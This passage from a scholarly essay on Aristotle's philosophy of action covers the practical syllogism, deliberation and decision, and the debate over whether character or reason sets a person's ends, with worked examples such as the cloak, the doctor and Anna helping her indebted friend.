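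Aristotle's physiology is obsolete, since nerves and the brain do most of what he assigned to blood vessels, breath and the heart. Corcilius and Gregoric note that the overall layout, in which signals travel from the senses to a centre and other signals travel from there to the limbs, has survived better.

### The drink and the cloak

At the start of *On the Motion of Animals* 7, Aristotle asks why thinking is sometimes followed by action and sometimes not. He answers by comparing action with drawing a conclusion. Someone who puts together the two premises of a proof immediately grasps what follows. In the practical case, the conclusion that follows from the two premises is an action. Scholars call this pattern the "practical syllogism".

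He gives several examples, of which the drink is the simplest and the cloak the most elaborate (701a17–33).

| Example | Step | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | "I should drink" | Desire (appetite) |
| Drink | "This is drink" | Cognition (perception, appearance or thought) |
| Drink | The person drinks at once | Action |
| Cloak | "I need a covering" | Desire |
| Cloak | "A cloak is a covering" | Cognition |
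| Cloak | "I need a cloak" | The same desire, now for something more definite |
| Cloak | "What I need, I should make" | Desire, now directed at making |
| Cloak | "I should make a cloak" | Conclusion, which Aristotle calls an action |
| Cloak | "If there is to be a cloak, this must come first" | Cognition, working back to a first step |
| Cloak | The person takes that step at once | Movement |

Aristotle himself labels the lines only in the drink example. The labels in the cloak example are based on his remark that the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible" (701a23–25). The line about making what one needs is odd, since most people who need a cloak could buy one. But without that line, the reasoning would end with a need and no plan to meet it.

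The word "good" in that remark causes trouble, because judging something good seems different from wanting it. Another of Aristotle's examples begins "every man ought to walk", and a person could believe that without wanting to walk. Holt (1995) describes two responses in *Aristotle on the Αρχή of Practical Reasoning*. Nussbaum held that the first premise of a real practical syllogism is one of the agent's desires, so the line about walking doesn't qualify unless the person wants to walk. Elizabeth Anscombe held that the first premise describes something the person must want if the reasoning is to lead to action, but that the wanting is not itself a premise.

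Anscombe's view is more plausible for human reasoning. Someone who reasons "I want a cigarette, so I should see a doctor about my smoking" has a desire as a premise but isn't acting on that desire. When people act on a desire, they usually think about the thing they want, not about their wanting it. Aristotle's example of the drink fits Nussbaum's view better, since he assigns its first line to appetite. On both views, the person has to want something before the premises lead to action, as Aristotle's argument in *On the Soul* requires.

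### In what sense is the conclusion an action?

Aristotle says that the conclusion "I should make a cloak" is an action (701a19–20), although it looks like a thought. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* allows the conclusion to be either an action or a statement that one should do something, which is immediately followed by action. Casanova, in *Una reconsideración del De Motu Animalium y el silogismo práctico*, denies that the treatise supports the view that the syllogism ends in an action rather than a judgement. The wording of the cloak conclusion supports Casanova, but a few lines later Aristotle repeats that the action is the conclusion and calls this clear.

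*Choice and Action in Aristotle* (Price 2016) offers a way to take Aristotle literally. Price argues that drawing the conclusion is already the first part of acting on the premises. Once someone has decided to make a cloak, working out what to do first is part of making it, just as cutting the cloth is. Price imagines visiting a friend who is bent over some drawings and says he is busy making a cloak. The friend hasn't touched any cloth, but what he says seems true. Price also relies on Oliver Primavesi's edition of the Greek, which has "he makes a cloak" where Nussbaum's text has "I should make a cloak".

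Aristotle says that the action follows if nothing prevents it, but on this reading he doesn't claim that a thought guarantees a finished product. Someone who falls ill while making a cloak was still making one, even if no cloak ever exists. Similarly, when a man in Aristotle's example concludes that he should make a house, "straightway" can only mean that he starts at once.

Price's reading works less well when there is a delay between the conclusion and the action. A person may conclude in June that they should make a cloak before winter and then do nothing until October. They have decided something, but it would be strange to say in July that they are making a cloak. Aristotle's examples avoid this problem because each is about something to do now. His claim is probably best limited to such cases, and even there he has to explain weakness of will, in which people reach the conclusion and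 don't act on it.

### What is the pattern for?

Scholars have traditionally taken the practical syllogism as a model of deliberation, in which a person starts from an end and looks for a way to reach it. Corcilius has argued since 2008 that it instead models how a movement is triggered. An animal wants something of a certain kind and perceives a thing of that kind within reach, and this desire and perception together set off the process in the body. On this reading, the premises stand for the two causes that are together enough to start a movement, rather than for the agent's reasons, and Aristotle uses human examples because the human case is the one we know best.

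Much of chapter 7 supports this. Aristotle opens it by asking when movement occurs, not how to reason well, and the treatise covers all animals, most of which can't reason at all. Just before the drink example, he says that the activity of desire takes the place of inquiry or thinking, and just after it he calls desire the last cause of movement (701a31–36). Pierre-Marie Morel holds a similar view in *Practical Syllogism in Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology* (2008). He places the syllogism within biology and argues that the conclusion's necessity isn't a matter of logical connections between propositions.

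Corcilius adds that movement follows if the desire is strong enough. Aristotle's bodily account makes this condition somewhat more informative than "decisively" in the *Metaphysics*, where the only sign that a desire was decisive was that the person acted on it. If desire involves heating, its strength could in principle be a fact about the body that doesn't depend on what the animal does next, though Aristotle doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

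Nussbaum's 1978 position shares something with both sides. She called the syllogism "a piece of formal apparatus" for explaining animals' actions by their desires and their perceptions or beliefs. She thought Aristotle borrowed the language of proof partly to give practical reasoning some of the prestige of his logic. But she also connected the syllogism with reasoning back from a goal to the first step towards it, which is closer to the traditional view.

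John Cooper also distinguished the syllogism from deliberation. In *Reason and Human Good in Aristotle* (1975), he held that deliberation ends once a person has settled on a definite kind of thing to do. The syllogism comes afterwards, when the person perceives that this is the occasion to do it. In a 2020 chapter on *On the Motion of Animals* 7, Cooper takes "I should drink" as a plain expression of thirst rather than a judgement, and says that drawing the conclusion is the beginning of the action.

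Price agrees with Corcilius that the syllogism is only an analogy in the case of other animals, but disagrees about people. His best evidence is a remark between the examples of the cloak and the drink, where Aristotle says that when someone thinks that walking is good for a man, the mind doesn't consider the obvious premise "I am a man" (701a25–29). If the premises only stood for a desire and a perception, it would make little sense to distinguish the premises people think through from those they skip. Corcilius has suggested that thinking slows down a process that would otherwise run by itself. Price finds this odd, because in cases like the cloak the person couldn't act without thinking.

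Deliberation is a search that can include dead ends and comparisons between options. The syllogism keeps only the steps that connect the chosen act with the goal, and Price doesn't conclude that it describes deliberation as it happens. If a man thinks of borrowing a blanket, finds that his neighbour is away and then settles on making a cloak, his syllogism leaves out the blanket even though he deliberated about it.

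The text supports Corcilius on the role of the syllogistic pattern in *On the Motion of Animals*, since the drink is as good an example as any and involves no deliberation. It supports Price on the cloak example, where the person must reason to a first step before there is anything to do "at once". The two readings are compatible if the syllogism shows what must be in place for a movement to start, and deliberation is one way people get it into place.

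## What does deliberation add to desire?

Someone can want to be warm without knowing how to get warm. In the cloak example, reasoning takes the person from wanting a covering to a first step. Aristotle calls this kind of reasoning deliberation (*bouleusis*), and he describes it in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3, on the way to defining decision.

### What people can deliberate about

Aristotle begins by listing things that no sensible person deliberates about (1112a21–b2):

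- eternal truths, for example that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure;
- events that always happen in the same way, such as solstices;
- events that happen irregularly, such as droughts;
- chance events, such as finding treasure;
- other people's affairs, as when a Spartan considers the best constitution for the Scythians;
- matters that an exact discipline has already settled, such as how to write the letters of the alphabet.

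Aristotle says we don't deliberate about most of these things because we can't bring them about ourselves. He excludes spelling for a different reason. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) treats it as one more thing that an individual has no power to change, but in III.3 Aristotle says only that "we have no doubt" how to write the letters. So deliberation seems to require both that the thing is up to the person and that it is unclear how to do it or how it will turn out.

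Medical treatment and making money meet both conditions. Aristotle adds that people deliberate more about navigation than about athletic training because navigation is a less exact art. He also says that they call in advisers on important questions because they don't trust their own judgement.

*Aristotle on Deliberation* (Kock, 2017) quotes two more examples from the *Eudemian Ethics*. People don't deliberate about the affairs of the Indians, which are not in their power, or about how to square the circle, which isn't a matter of action. By this standard, a geometer who spends years on that problem isn't deliberating. People don't deliberate about the past either, as the example of Troy showed. Aristotle quotes the tragedian Agathon, who wrote that even a god can't undo what has been done.

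These limits are looser than they sound. A farmer can't deliberate about whether it will rain, but can deliberate about whether to store grain in case it doesn't. Aristotle also counts what our friends can do for us as in our power, since it starts with us (1112b27–28). But there is no point in deliberating about whether this is bread or has baked properly, because we can look. Aristotle says that if people deliberated about that as well, they would never stop.

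### Working back from the end

Aristotle describes the procedure in a few lines (1112b15–27), which come to this:

1. The person takes some end as given.
2. They ask what would bring it about.
3. If several things would, they pick the one that does so "most easily and best". If only one would, they keep it.
4. They ask how to bring that thing about, and carry on in the same way until they reach something they can do now.
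5. If they need something impossible, such as money they can't get, they drop the plan.
6. Otherwise they act, starting with the step they found last.

Step 3 raises a problem, because the easiest way is often not the best. Aristotle doesn't say in III.3 how to weigh one against the other. In *On the Soul* III.11 he says that choosing between two courses requires a single standard to measure them by (434a7–10), which is surprisingly close to Socrates' art of measurement. But he doesn't say that the standard is pleasure, and it may vary with the end.

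Step 5 also needs more detail. Aristotle says that people give up the search when they meet an impossibility, but he presumably doesn't mean that one refusal from a bank should stop someone from buying a house. If step 3 turned up several ways to reach the goal, it is natural to go back and try another. Much later, programmers built this kind of backward search into planning software.

Aristotle compares the person deliberating to someone analysing a geometrical figure (1112b20–24). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Analysis* quotes a description of the method by Pappus, a Greek mathematician who wrote about six centuries later. The geometer assumes the problem is solved and works back until he reaches something he can do or something he knows is impossible. If he can do it, he can solve the problem, and the proof follows the same steps in reverse.

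Constructing an equilateral triangle on a given line AB is a simple case. Suppose the triangle is already there, with its third corner at C. Then C is as far from A as B is, so it lies on the circle around A that passes through B, and likewise on the circle around B that passes through A. Anyone with a compass can draw those circles, so the analysis stops there. To construct the triangle, the geometer starts with the circles, which he thought of last, then marks a point where they cross and joins it to A and B. Likewise, Aristotle says, the last step we reach in deliberation is the first we take when we act (1112b23–24).

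The comparison with geometry fits the order of the steps in deliberation better than the strength of the connections between them. If someone wants a triangle with sides of 3, 1 and 1, the two circles never meet, because no such triangle is possible. In deliberation, a dead end usually rules out only one way of reaching the goal. A geometer who draws the circles correctly is also certain to get the triangle. But Aristotle says that deliberation is about things that happen in a certain way only for the most part, so a sailor may choose the best route and still sink.

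### The doctor and the friend

Aristotle's most detailed example of working back from an end is in *Metaphysics* VII.7, which is about how things come to be. A doctor starts from what health is and reasons that for this patient to be healthy, the body must be in a uniform or balanced state, which requires warmth. Aristotle says the doctor continues "until he reduces the matter to a final something which he himself can produce" (1032b8–9). In this example, the final step is warmth, which the doctor produces by rubbing (1032b25–26).

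| Order of thinking | Order of treatment |
|---|---|
| Health | Rubbing |
| Balance | Warmth |
| Warmth | Balance |
| Rubbing | Health |

Aristotle calls the reasoning down to the last step "thinking" and everything from that step onwards "making" (1032b15–17).

Scholars nearly always treat this passage as a description of deliberation. Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, objects that Aristotle never mentions deliberation there. He adds that the doctor's reasoning has the form "if there is to be health, there must be balance", whereas in III.3 people look for whatever will promote their end and may find several things that would. The warning is fair, but the doctor is also Aristotle's first example of someone deliberating in III.3, so it would be odd if the two passages were unrelated. The chain is probably best understood as the part of a doctor's thinking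 that could come from a textbook, since a doctor whose patient has sore skin still has to decide between rubbing and blankets.

Suppose Anna's friend owes £4,000 to a lender and is falling behind, and she wants to help him. Paying off the debt would be quickest, but she doesn't have the money. She could lend him part of it, but he is already ashamed of owing money, and owing it to her might spoil the friendship. A debt adviser could probably get his payments reduced. He won't go alone, so she would have to go with him, and they need an appointment. She can ring the adviser now, so she does.

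Anna's steps have the same shape as the doctor's, but the doctor knows what health is before starting and is guided by that knowledge throughout, while Anna starts with only a rough idea of what helping would be. If it just meant getting rid of the debt, she could nag her friend into selling the car he needs for work. So she also has to work out what would count as helping this person.

How Anna makes the call also matters. If she makes it with obvious contempt, the payments may still come down, but she hasn't acted as a good friend. Rubbing a patient's back, by contrast, warms it equally well whether the doctor is bored or kind. Aristotle calls the doctor's work production and Anna's call action.

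According to Müller, the difference lies in the role of desire. Someone can work out how to cure a fever without wanting to cure anyone, and any doctor can use the resulting recipe. Practical thinking, he argues, starts from the thinker's desire for the thing they are working out how to promote, so it can't be separated from the person who does it. An advice columnist seems to be a counterexample, since she could go through all of Anna's steps without caring about the friend. Müller could answer that the columnist is reasoning more like the author of a medical textbook. But then thinking is practical because of why someone does it, and the steps could be the same as in thinking that isn't practical.

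### What a decision is

When Anna settles on ringing the adviser, she makes a decision (*prohairesis*), which Aristotle defines as "deliberate desire of things in our own power" (1113a10–11). In III.2 he first rules out four other things that people had taken decision to be. He also says decision is narrower than voluntary action, since children, animals and adults acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily but not on a decision.

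Decision isn't appetite, because animals have appetites but don't decide. People who lack self-control act on appetite and against their decision, and self-controlled people do the reverse (1111b13–15). Aristotle adds that appetite can be contrary to decision but not to another appetite. A tired person at a party may want both another drink and some sleep, but Aristotle may mean that these appetites compete without being contrary, since both are for something pleasant. A decision to have a tooth out, however, goes against pleasure altogether. As for spirit, he says that acts of anger come from decision least of all.

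Wish is closer to decision. But people can wish to live for ever, and anyone who claimed to have decided to would seem silly. Wish is also more about the end. We wish to be healthy, and we decide on the things that will make us healthy (1111b26–28).

Aristotle discusses opinion at the greatest length, and it matters most for whether knowledge is enough to make people act. He accepts that an opinion may come before a decision or go along with it, but denies that the two are the same. People have opinions about everything, including eternal and impossible things. Opinions are true or false, while decisions are good or bad. Our decisions, unlike our opinions, make us the kind of people we are. We decide to get or avoid things, whereas an opinion is about what a thing is or whom it is good for. Finally, some people have fairly good opinions but decide badly because of vice (1112a8–11). Anna could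 still think that her friend needs an adviser if she didn't care what happened to him, but then she wouldn't decide to ring anyone.

The *Eudemian Ethics* says that every decision is of something and for the sake of something. Price argues that it is of an act, such as taking a walk, and for the sake of a goal, such as health. He also thinks we decide between alternative ways of reaching a given goal. The Greek word supports this, since *prohairesis* suggests taking one thing before others, as Aristotle points out (1112a16–17). But Aristotle allows in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3 that sometimes only one thing would achieve the end. Cammack answers that even then there are two options, to do it or not to do it. That is true, but it leaves little to compare, and deliberation in such a case consists in finding the one way that exists.

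An example in III.1 shows how a decision can differ from the desire that led to it. In a storm, sailors throw their cargo overboard (1110a8–11). Nobody wants to lose cargo for its own sake, but any sensible person will throw it away to save the crew. So the sailors start with a wish to survive and end with a desire to do something they would normally hate. Deliberation has given their wish a new object, one they can act on. It need not have added any motivating force, since all of that could come from the wish.

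Aristotle doesn't say outright whether deliberation adds anything to desire. In VI.2 he calls decision "either desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire" (1139b4–5) and doesn't choose between the two. In III.3 he says that people stop deliberating when they have traced the source of movement back to themselves, and in particular to their ruling part, which decides. He compares this to the kings in Homer, who announced to the people what they had chosen (1113a5–9). Reason has more authority in this comparison than in the storm example, since a king does more than find ways to satisfy his subjects.

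Aristotle also says that once we have decided as a result of deliberation, "we desire in accordance with our deliberation" (1113a12). But people don't always come to want what their ends require. A man may wish to be healthy, work out that he needs an operation, and feel no desire to have it. Aristotle would have to say that this man has a wish, and an opinion about how to fulfil it, but hasn't yet made a decision. That is consistent, but it makes desire part of the definition of a decision, and it doesn't explain why some people who desire an end come to desire the means to it and others don't.

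### Does Aristotle mean that nobody deliberates about ends?

Aristotle says, in Ross's translation, that "we deliberate not about ends but about means" (1112b11–12). A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. On the narrowest reading, we deliberate only to find what will bring about a goal we have already settled on, as a drug brings about relief from pain.

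This doesn't fit Anna very well, and it fits happiness even less. Everyone wants a good life, but "a good life" is so vague that nobody can look for its causes without some idea of what it would contain. If deliberation can't help with this, it leaves out much of the thinking people most need to do.

The word "means" makes the narrow reading look more secure than it is. Aristotle's Greek is *ta pros to telos*, literally "the things towards the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two ways for something to be towards an end. It can help to cause the end, as making a cloak helps to keep someone warm. Or it can be a constituent of the end, so that its existence already counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. Playing the first movement of a symphony, for example, is part of playing the symphony, not a cause of it.

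If the phrase covers constituents, people can deliberate about what their ends consist in, and III.3 doesn't rule this out. John Cooper, Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum hold views of this kind. Irwin adds that reason can then give people new wishes for particular ends, because someone who concludes that friendship is part of a good life will come to wish for friendship as an end.

Wiggins also argues from Aristotle's remark that decisions reveal character better than actions do (1111b5–6). He thinks that if decisions were only about efficient causes, it would be hard to see why they should distinguish good people from bad. In his view, they do so because they show what a person takes the end to be. A self-indulgent man's decisions, for example, show that he has the wrong idea of a good life. But the narrow reading can explain the remark too. Every decision is for the sake of something,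 so we learn much more about a man's goals from knowing what he decided, and why, than from seeing him act without knowing his reason.

Cammack defends the denial at face value, with several arguments:

- If working out what an end consists in counts as deliberating about things towards the end, there is nothing left for "deliberating about the end" to mean.
- Aristotle repeats the denial several times, in more than one work.
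- When he investigates what happiness is, he uses verbs such as "consider", "search for" and "define", and never "deliberate".
- People can deliberate only about what is in their power, and what happiness consists in is not. Friendship makes a life better whatever anyone decides.

The first argument is unconvincing because the question of whether to pursue the end at all would still remain. For example, a doctor can ask what counts as health for a 90-year-old patient without asking whether to heal.

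The argument from what is in our power has a different problem, which is that it would rule out too much. Doctors deliberate about which drug to give, even though it isn't in their power to decide which drug cures a fever. Likewise, whether friendship belongs to a good life may be a fact about human beings, but spending the evening with a friend is in our power. Wiggins can agree with Cammack that people discover the constituents of happiness rather than choose them. In fact, he says that for Aristotle we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round.

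Cammack's evidence from Aristotle's vocabulary is stronger. Wiggins cites three passages for the idea of a constituent, one from *Metaphysics* VII.7 and two from the *Politics*. In the *Metaphysics* passage, which discusses the doctor, Aristotle says that warmth is either a part of health or leads to something that is a part of health (1032b26–28), which shows that he had the idea of a constituent. But none of the three passages contains the verb for deliberating, as Cammack points out when she discusses Nussbaum, who relies on the same texts.

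Part of the dispute is about how to describe cases that both sides accept as deliberation. Wiggins says that someone who wants an amusing evening has to find out what would qualify as one before looking for means. Cammack replies that going to the pub, playing pool and watching television are three means to an amusing evening, and that nobody needs a definition to choose between them. Wiggins seems right that going to the pub would qualify as the amusing evening, since it doesn't cause a further one later. Cammack seems right that Aristotle could still count it as something towards an end.

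They also agree that people can deliberate about most goals between going to the pub and happiness. Cammack accepts that nearly everything people call an end is also a way of reaching some further end, so someone can deliberate about whether to become a doctor as a way of living well. She even accepts that communities can deliberate about the general purpose of medicine, such as whether doctors should prolong life in all circumstances or spare pain. But she thinks that an individual can't deliberate about happiness and its constituents, and that another part of reason grasps these.

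In a passage that Müller quotes from the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that the end is a starting point and a hypothesis, like the hypotheses of the theoretical sciences, and gives the example of people deliberating about whether to go to war (1227a5–18). They must already have something that they would be fighting for. So every stretch of deliberation holds something fixed, but this doesn't rule out thinking about it on another occasion.

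So the phrase "things towards the end" is wide enough to include constituents of the end, and the narrowest reading is probably wrong. Cammack is probably right that Aristotle wouldn't have called a general inquiry into happiness "deliberation". But it is hard to distinguish that inquiry sharply from Anna's attempt to work out what helping her friend would consist in, which ends in a phone call. On either reading, thought alone is not sufficient for action. Even if Anna deliberates about what helping consists in, she does so because she already wants to help.

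### Deliberating well

In VI.9 Aristotle argues that deliberating well is correctness in the thinking itself, after ruling out knowledge, good guessing and opinion. People don't inquire into what they already know. Guessing is quick and involves no reasoning, and he mentions a saying that people should deliberate slowly and act quickly on the result. Someone with an opinion has already reached an answer, while someone who is deliberating is still looking for one.

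Deliberation can correctly identify the means to a bad end. A fraudster, for example, may work out exactly how to get hold of a widow's savings. Aristotle says that a clever person who is bad or lacks self-control will get what he set out to get, and in that sense will have deliberated correctly, but "will have got for himself a great evil" (1142b18–20). Since deliberating well is supposed to be a good thing, Aristotle concludes that it has to reach something good.

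The fraudster would deny that he has got anything evil for himself. Aristotle can answer him only by relying on his view that a good life consists largely in acting well, so that someone who cheats a widow damages his own life however rich he becomes. Aristotle doesn't argue for this view in VI.9, but without it he would show only that the fraudster's deliberation is bad for the widow.

Someone can arrive at the right thing to do without deliberating well, if they get there "by a false syllogism", which has a false middle term. Suppose Anna rings the adviser because she believes the lender is about to seize her friend's car. The lender has no such plan, but the interest is ruining her friend, so ringing is still the right thing to do. By Aristotle's standard, she hasn't deliberated well. Nor has someone who takes far too long, since good deliberation must also take the right amount of time.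 Aristotle then distinguishes deliberating well about a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which means succeeding with regard to the end of life as a whole.

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the comparison with geometry to explain why a bad person can't deliberate well. A geometer who has to put a square inside a circle must construct it by the rules, and someone who just sketches four lines gets only something that looks like a square. Similarly, a person deliberating about how to get wealth has to get it in a way that keeps it good for them, and wealth gained by fraud only looks like what they were after. On this view, good character works like the rules of construction because it keeps people from steps that would spoil the end.

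This explains VI.9 better than it explains III.3, where Aristotle tells people to look for the easiest and best way and says nothing about rules. But "best" could easily include what Callard has in mind. Anna could get £4,000 by stealing it from her employer, and a good friend probably wouldn't even consider this.

In the last sentence of VI.9, Aristotle says that good deliberation is correctness about what promotes the end, "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension" (1142b32–33). Wiggins takes this sentence to support his view that finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, which belongs to practical wisdom. But the Greek is ambiguous. Practical wisdom could be a true grasp of the end or only of what promotes it. If it is only a grasp of what promotes the end, people must get their ends right in some other way, perhaps through good character.

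## Does character or reason set the goal?

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, Aristotle seems to say that character sets the goal. He says that virtue, meaning virtue of character, makes the goal right, and practical wisdom makes right the things towards it (1144a7–9). He repeats the division at the end of VI.13, where virtue determines the end and practical wisdom gets us to do what leads to it (1145a4–6). Taken at face value, this means that people get their ends from how they have learned to feel and desire, and that even the best thinking only helps them achieve those ends.

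Most commentators have not taken it at face value. They think reason must help people see which ends are good, and they can cite other passages in which Aristotle seems to agree. The dispute affects how much he means by saying that thought by itself moves nothing. If reason can set a goal, thought does more than find ways to satisfy an existing desire.

### The evidence for character

The sentence in VI.12 is part of Aristotle's answer to a puzzle about whether practical wisdom is any use (1143b18–33). Good people already do what is just and generous, so they don't seem to need it. People who aren't yet good could ask someone wise what to do, just as people who want to be healthy see a doctor instead of studying medicine. Aristotle replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He adds that it does produce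 something, and divides the work between it and virtue.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle*, an article on this chapter, points out that the division doesn't solve the puzzle on the usual reading. If practical wisdom only finds the means to good ends, people with good ends could get the means from an adviser. The article also denies that the division has to be exclusive. A few lines later Aristotle says that virtue makes the decision right (1144a20), but he also says that no decision is right without practical wisdom (1145a4–5). So when he says that one thing makes another right, he needn't mean that it does so alone. This is a good argument, so the sentence can't settle the dispute by itself.

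Aristotle's discussion of the same subject in *Eudemian Ethics* II.11 is harder to explain away. He asks whether virtue makes the goal right or the things towards it, and answers that it makes the goal right, because people don't reach the goal by inference or reasoning (1227b22–25). He again uses the example of the doctor who takes health for granted, and again compares ends to the hypotheses of mathematics. He then argues that either reasoning or virtue makes the goal right, and that since reasoning doesn't, virtue does.

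Aristotle points out that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. This does not show that reasoning never sets our goals, since people may have come to value health by thinking about it on some other occasion. Aristotle also concludes that character sets the goal because reasoning does not. This assumes that they are the only two candidates, but the intellect might grasp ends without inferring them, as Aristotle thinks it grasps the first principles of a science.

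Aristotle also compares action with mathematics in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.8, where he says that reasoning doesn't teach the starting-points in either, and that virtue, whether natural or formed by habit, teaches right belief about the starting-point (1151a15–19). His remarks in VI.5 on how pleasure corrupts people's view of their end give weaker support to the claim that character sets the goal. He explains the Greek word for temperance there as "preserving practical wisdom" (1140b11–20), but temperance could preserve a judgement that the person first reached by thinking.

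### The apparent good

If character does affect people's goals, Aristotle needs to explain how. He does so partly in III.4, where he asks whether people wish for the good or for what seems good to them. Both answers raise problems. If people wish only for the good, then someone who pursues the wrong thing isn't wishing for it at all, which is absurd. If they wish for whatever seems good, then nothing is by nature the object of wish, and one person's goal is as correct as another's.

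Aristotle holds that the true object of wish is the good, but that each person wishes for what appears good to them. For a good person, the two are the same. He compares good people to healthy ones. Truly wholesome food suits a healthy body, while something else may suit a sick one, and we trust healthy people to judge what is bitter or sweet. Likewise, good people see the truth about what is worth wishing for.

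Most mistakes come from pleasure, which appears good when it isn't. In *Eudemian Ethics* II.10, Aristotle says that what is pleasant appears good to the soul, and what is more pleasant appears better. So people who enjoy different things see different things as good. When a friend asks for help moving house on Saturday, someone who enjoys being useful sees a good way to spend the day, and someone who enjoys only comfort sees a wasted day. They disagree because they start from different premises, and neither has reasoned badly.

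### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Two people with different ends, such as a forger and a surgeon, may be equally good at achieving them. Aristotle calls this ability cleverness (*deinotes*) and defines it as being able to do what leads to whatever mark we have set ourselves, and to hit it (1144a23–26). Cleverness deserves praise if the mark is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the mark is bad.

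Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Aristotle's argument for the difference is also his argument that nobody can be practically wise without being good (1144a29–36):

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the end, such as "since what is best is such and such".
2. Practical wisdom reaches the truth, so a practically wise person must start from a true premise about what is best.
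3. Only a good person can see what is best, because vice distorts people's view of it.
4. So nobody is practically wise without being good.

Aristotle leaves the second step unstated, but he needs it. Most readers will doubt the third. A crook who has read the *Ethics* could say that the best life consists in acting well. Aristotle could answer that the crook can say this without believing it. In VI.8 he says something similar about young people, who can state the first principles of philosophy without being convinced of them (1142a19–20). This answer is plausible for people who say the right thing and never feel drawn to it. But it makes "seeing" the end partly a matter of wanting it, which makes it less surprising that only good people see it.

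Interpreters usually take cleverness to be skill at working out the means. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* takes it to be skill at carrying out a decision, which fits Aristotle's talk of "doing" things and hitting the mark. A swindler who plans a perfect fraud and then blushes while telling the lie isn't clever in this sense. Practical wisdom would also involve carrying out decisions, but with an understanding of why the act is a fine one. If a man visits a bereaved neighbour only because his wife told him to, and doesn't see the point, he will probably talk about the wrong things and leave too early. This gives Aristotle a better answer to the puzzle about advisers, since people can get a plan from someone else but not the understanding they need to act on it well.

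### Natural virtue and the body without sight

In VI.13 Aristotle also argues that nobody is fully good without practical wisdom. He grants that people are in some sense brave, just or temperate from birth, and calls this natural virtue. He says that children and animals have it, but that it is harmful without intelligence. He compares someone who has only natural virtue to a strong body that falls heavily when it moves because it can't see (1144b10–12). Once such a person acquires intelligence, they act better, and the state they already had becomes virtue in the strict sense.

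A generous boy who gives his family's rent money to a stranger with a sad story acts on a good impulse, but he does more damage than a meaner child would have. If he lacks only a sense of how to help people, he already has the right goal, and practical wisdom will only guide him towards it. If he doesn't understand what generosity is for, practical wisdom will also correct the goal.

Aristotle's image slightly favours the first answer, because someone who stumbles may know where they are going and fail to see what is in the way. But in VI.12 he calls the capacity that becomes practical wisdom an "eye of the soul", and says that it doesn't reach its developed state without virtue, because the end is evident only to a good person. Here the eye apparently sees the end itself. VII.8 favours the first answer again, since Aristotle says there that even natural virtue can teach right belief about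 the starting-point. The boy with the rent money is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Aristotle concludes that Socrates was wrong to think that the virtues are forms of practical wisdom but right that they require it. In his view, virtue involves right reason and doesn't merely agree with it, as a well-trained child's state might (1144b26–30). He also argues that although someone can be naturally brave and naturally mean, anyone with practical wisdom has every virtue in the strict sense (1144b32–1145a2). This follows if a single vice is enough to distort a person's view of how to live, but it is hard to believe, because most of us know someone who is honest and brave but can't control their temper. Peter Geach, Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre, who all helped to revive interest in Aristotle's ethics in the 20th century, rejected the claim.

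Both sides in the modern debate accept that virtue and practical wisdom each require the other, but this doesn't settle which of them supplies the goal. People can still acquire both, because they can start with good impulses, good habits and some cleverness, and develop the two together. The mutual dependence would prevent this only if people had to acquire one completely before starting on the other.

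### Moss's case for character

In the 19th century Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller argued that character alone supplies the goal, but few scholars followed them. Jessica Moss revived the view in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and in a book the following year. Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, quotes her thesis that "our ends themselves are set by our ethical characters" and that we use practical intellect only to work out how to pursue them.

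She differs from Walter and Zeller mainly in explaining how character could do this. On her reading, the part of the soul without reason does more than push people around. It can also find things good or bad, by means of appearance (*phantasia*). The process goes roughly like this:

1. A child does generous things, perhaps because a parent insists, and gradually comes to enjoy them.
2. The enjoyment leaves traces in memory, and these build up into a general appearance of generous action as good.
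3. The intellect puts this appearance into concepts, so that the person now believes that acting generously is good and can reason from that belief.
4. Practical wisdom works out what would be generous in a particular situation, and how to do it.

The last step gives reason a large role, because Moss takes "the things towards the end" to include far more than tools and causes. Reason discovers whether generosity calls for a loan, a gift or a kind word, while character contributes only the broad goal of acting virtuously. Sapkota rejects her reading but says he agrees with much of her account of this broad goal, and disagrees mainly because he uses "end" for something more concrete. To that extent the two sides disagree over the meaning of a word, as Wiggins and Cammack partly did about deliberation.

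Moss argues that appearance doesn't involve reason, partly on the basis of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.2, where Aristotle says that a pleasant thing can appear good to people who don't believe it is good, because appearance and belief are in different parts of the soul (1235b26–29). For example, a cigarette can still look good to a smoker who wants to stop. Aristotle does distinguish perceptual appearance from a kind that involves reasoning, but Moss takes the second kind to be ordinary appearance that people use in their reasoning.

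Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, tests this account on a soldier who fights to the death for his city. On Moss's reading, the soldier sees this as the best thing to do because he takes pleasure in imagining it. In III.9 Aristotle accepts that a brave person's death is painful, and says that acting virtuously is not always pleasant, except so far as it achieves its end (1117b15–16). So the soldier could take pleasure in the thought of having stood by his city. But it is difficult to see how an appearance that owed nothing to reason could show him that, because no one could picture loyalty to a city without some understanding of what a city is. Moss accepts that concepts help to determine what people perceive, and if they do, reason has already contributed to how the goal appears.

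### The case for reason

Commentators who think that people need reason to recognize good ends are often called rationalists. Aspasius, the earliest known commentator on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, held this view in the 2nd century, and its modern defenders include John Cooper, Norman Dahl and Terence Irwin. Hämäläinen begins the case for it with I.13, where Aristotle says that reason urges people towards what is best and that the desiring part of the soul can obey reason. If the desiring part set all the ends and reason only served them, it would be strange to say that desire obeys reason.

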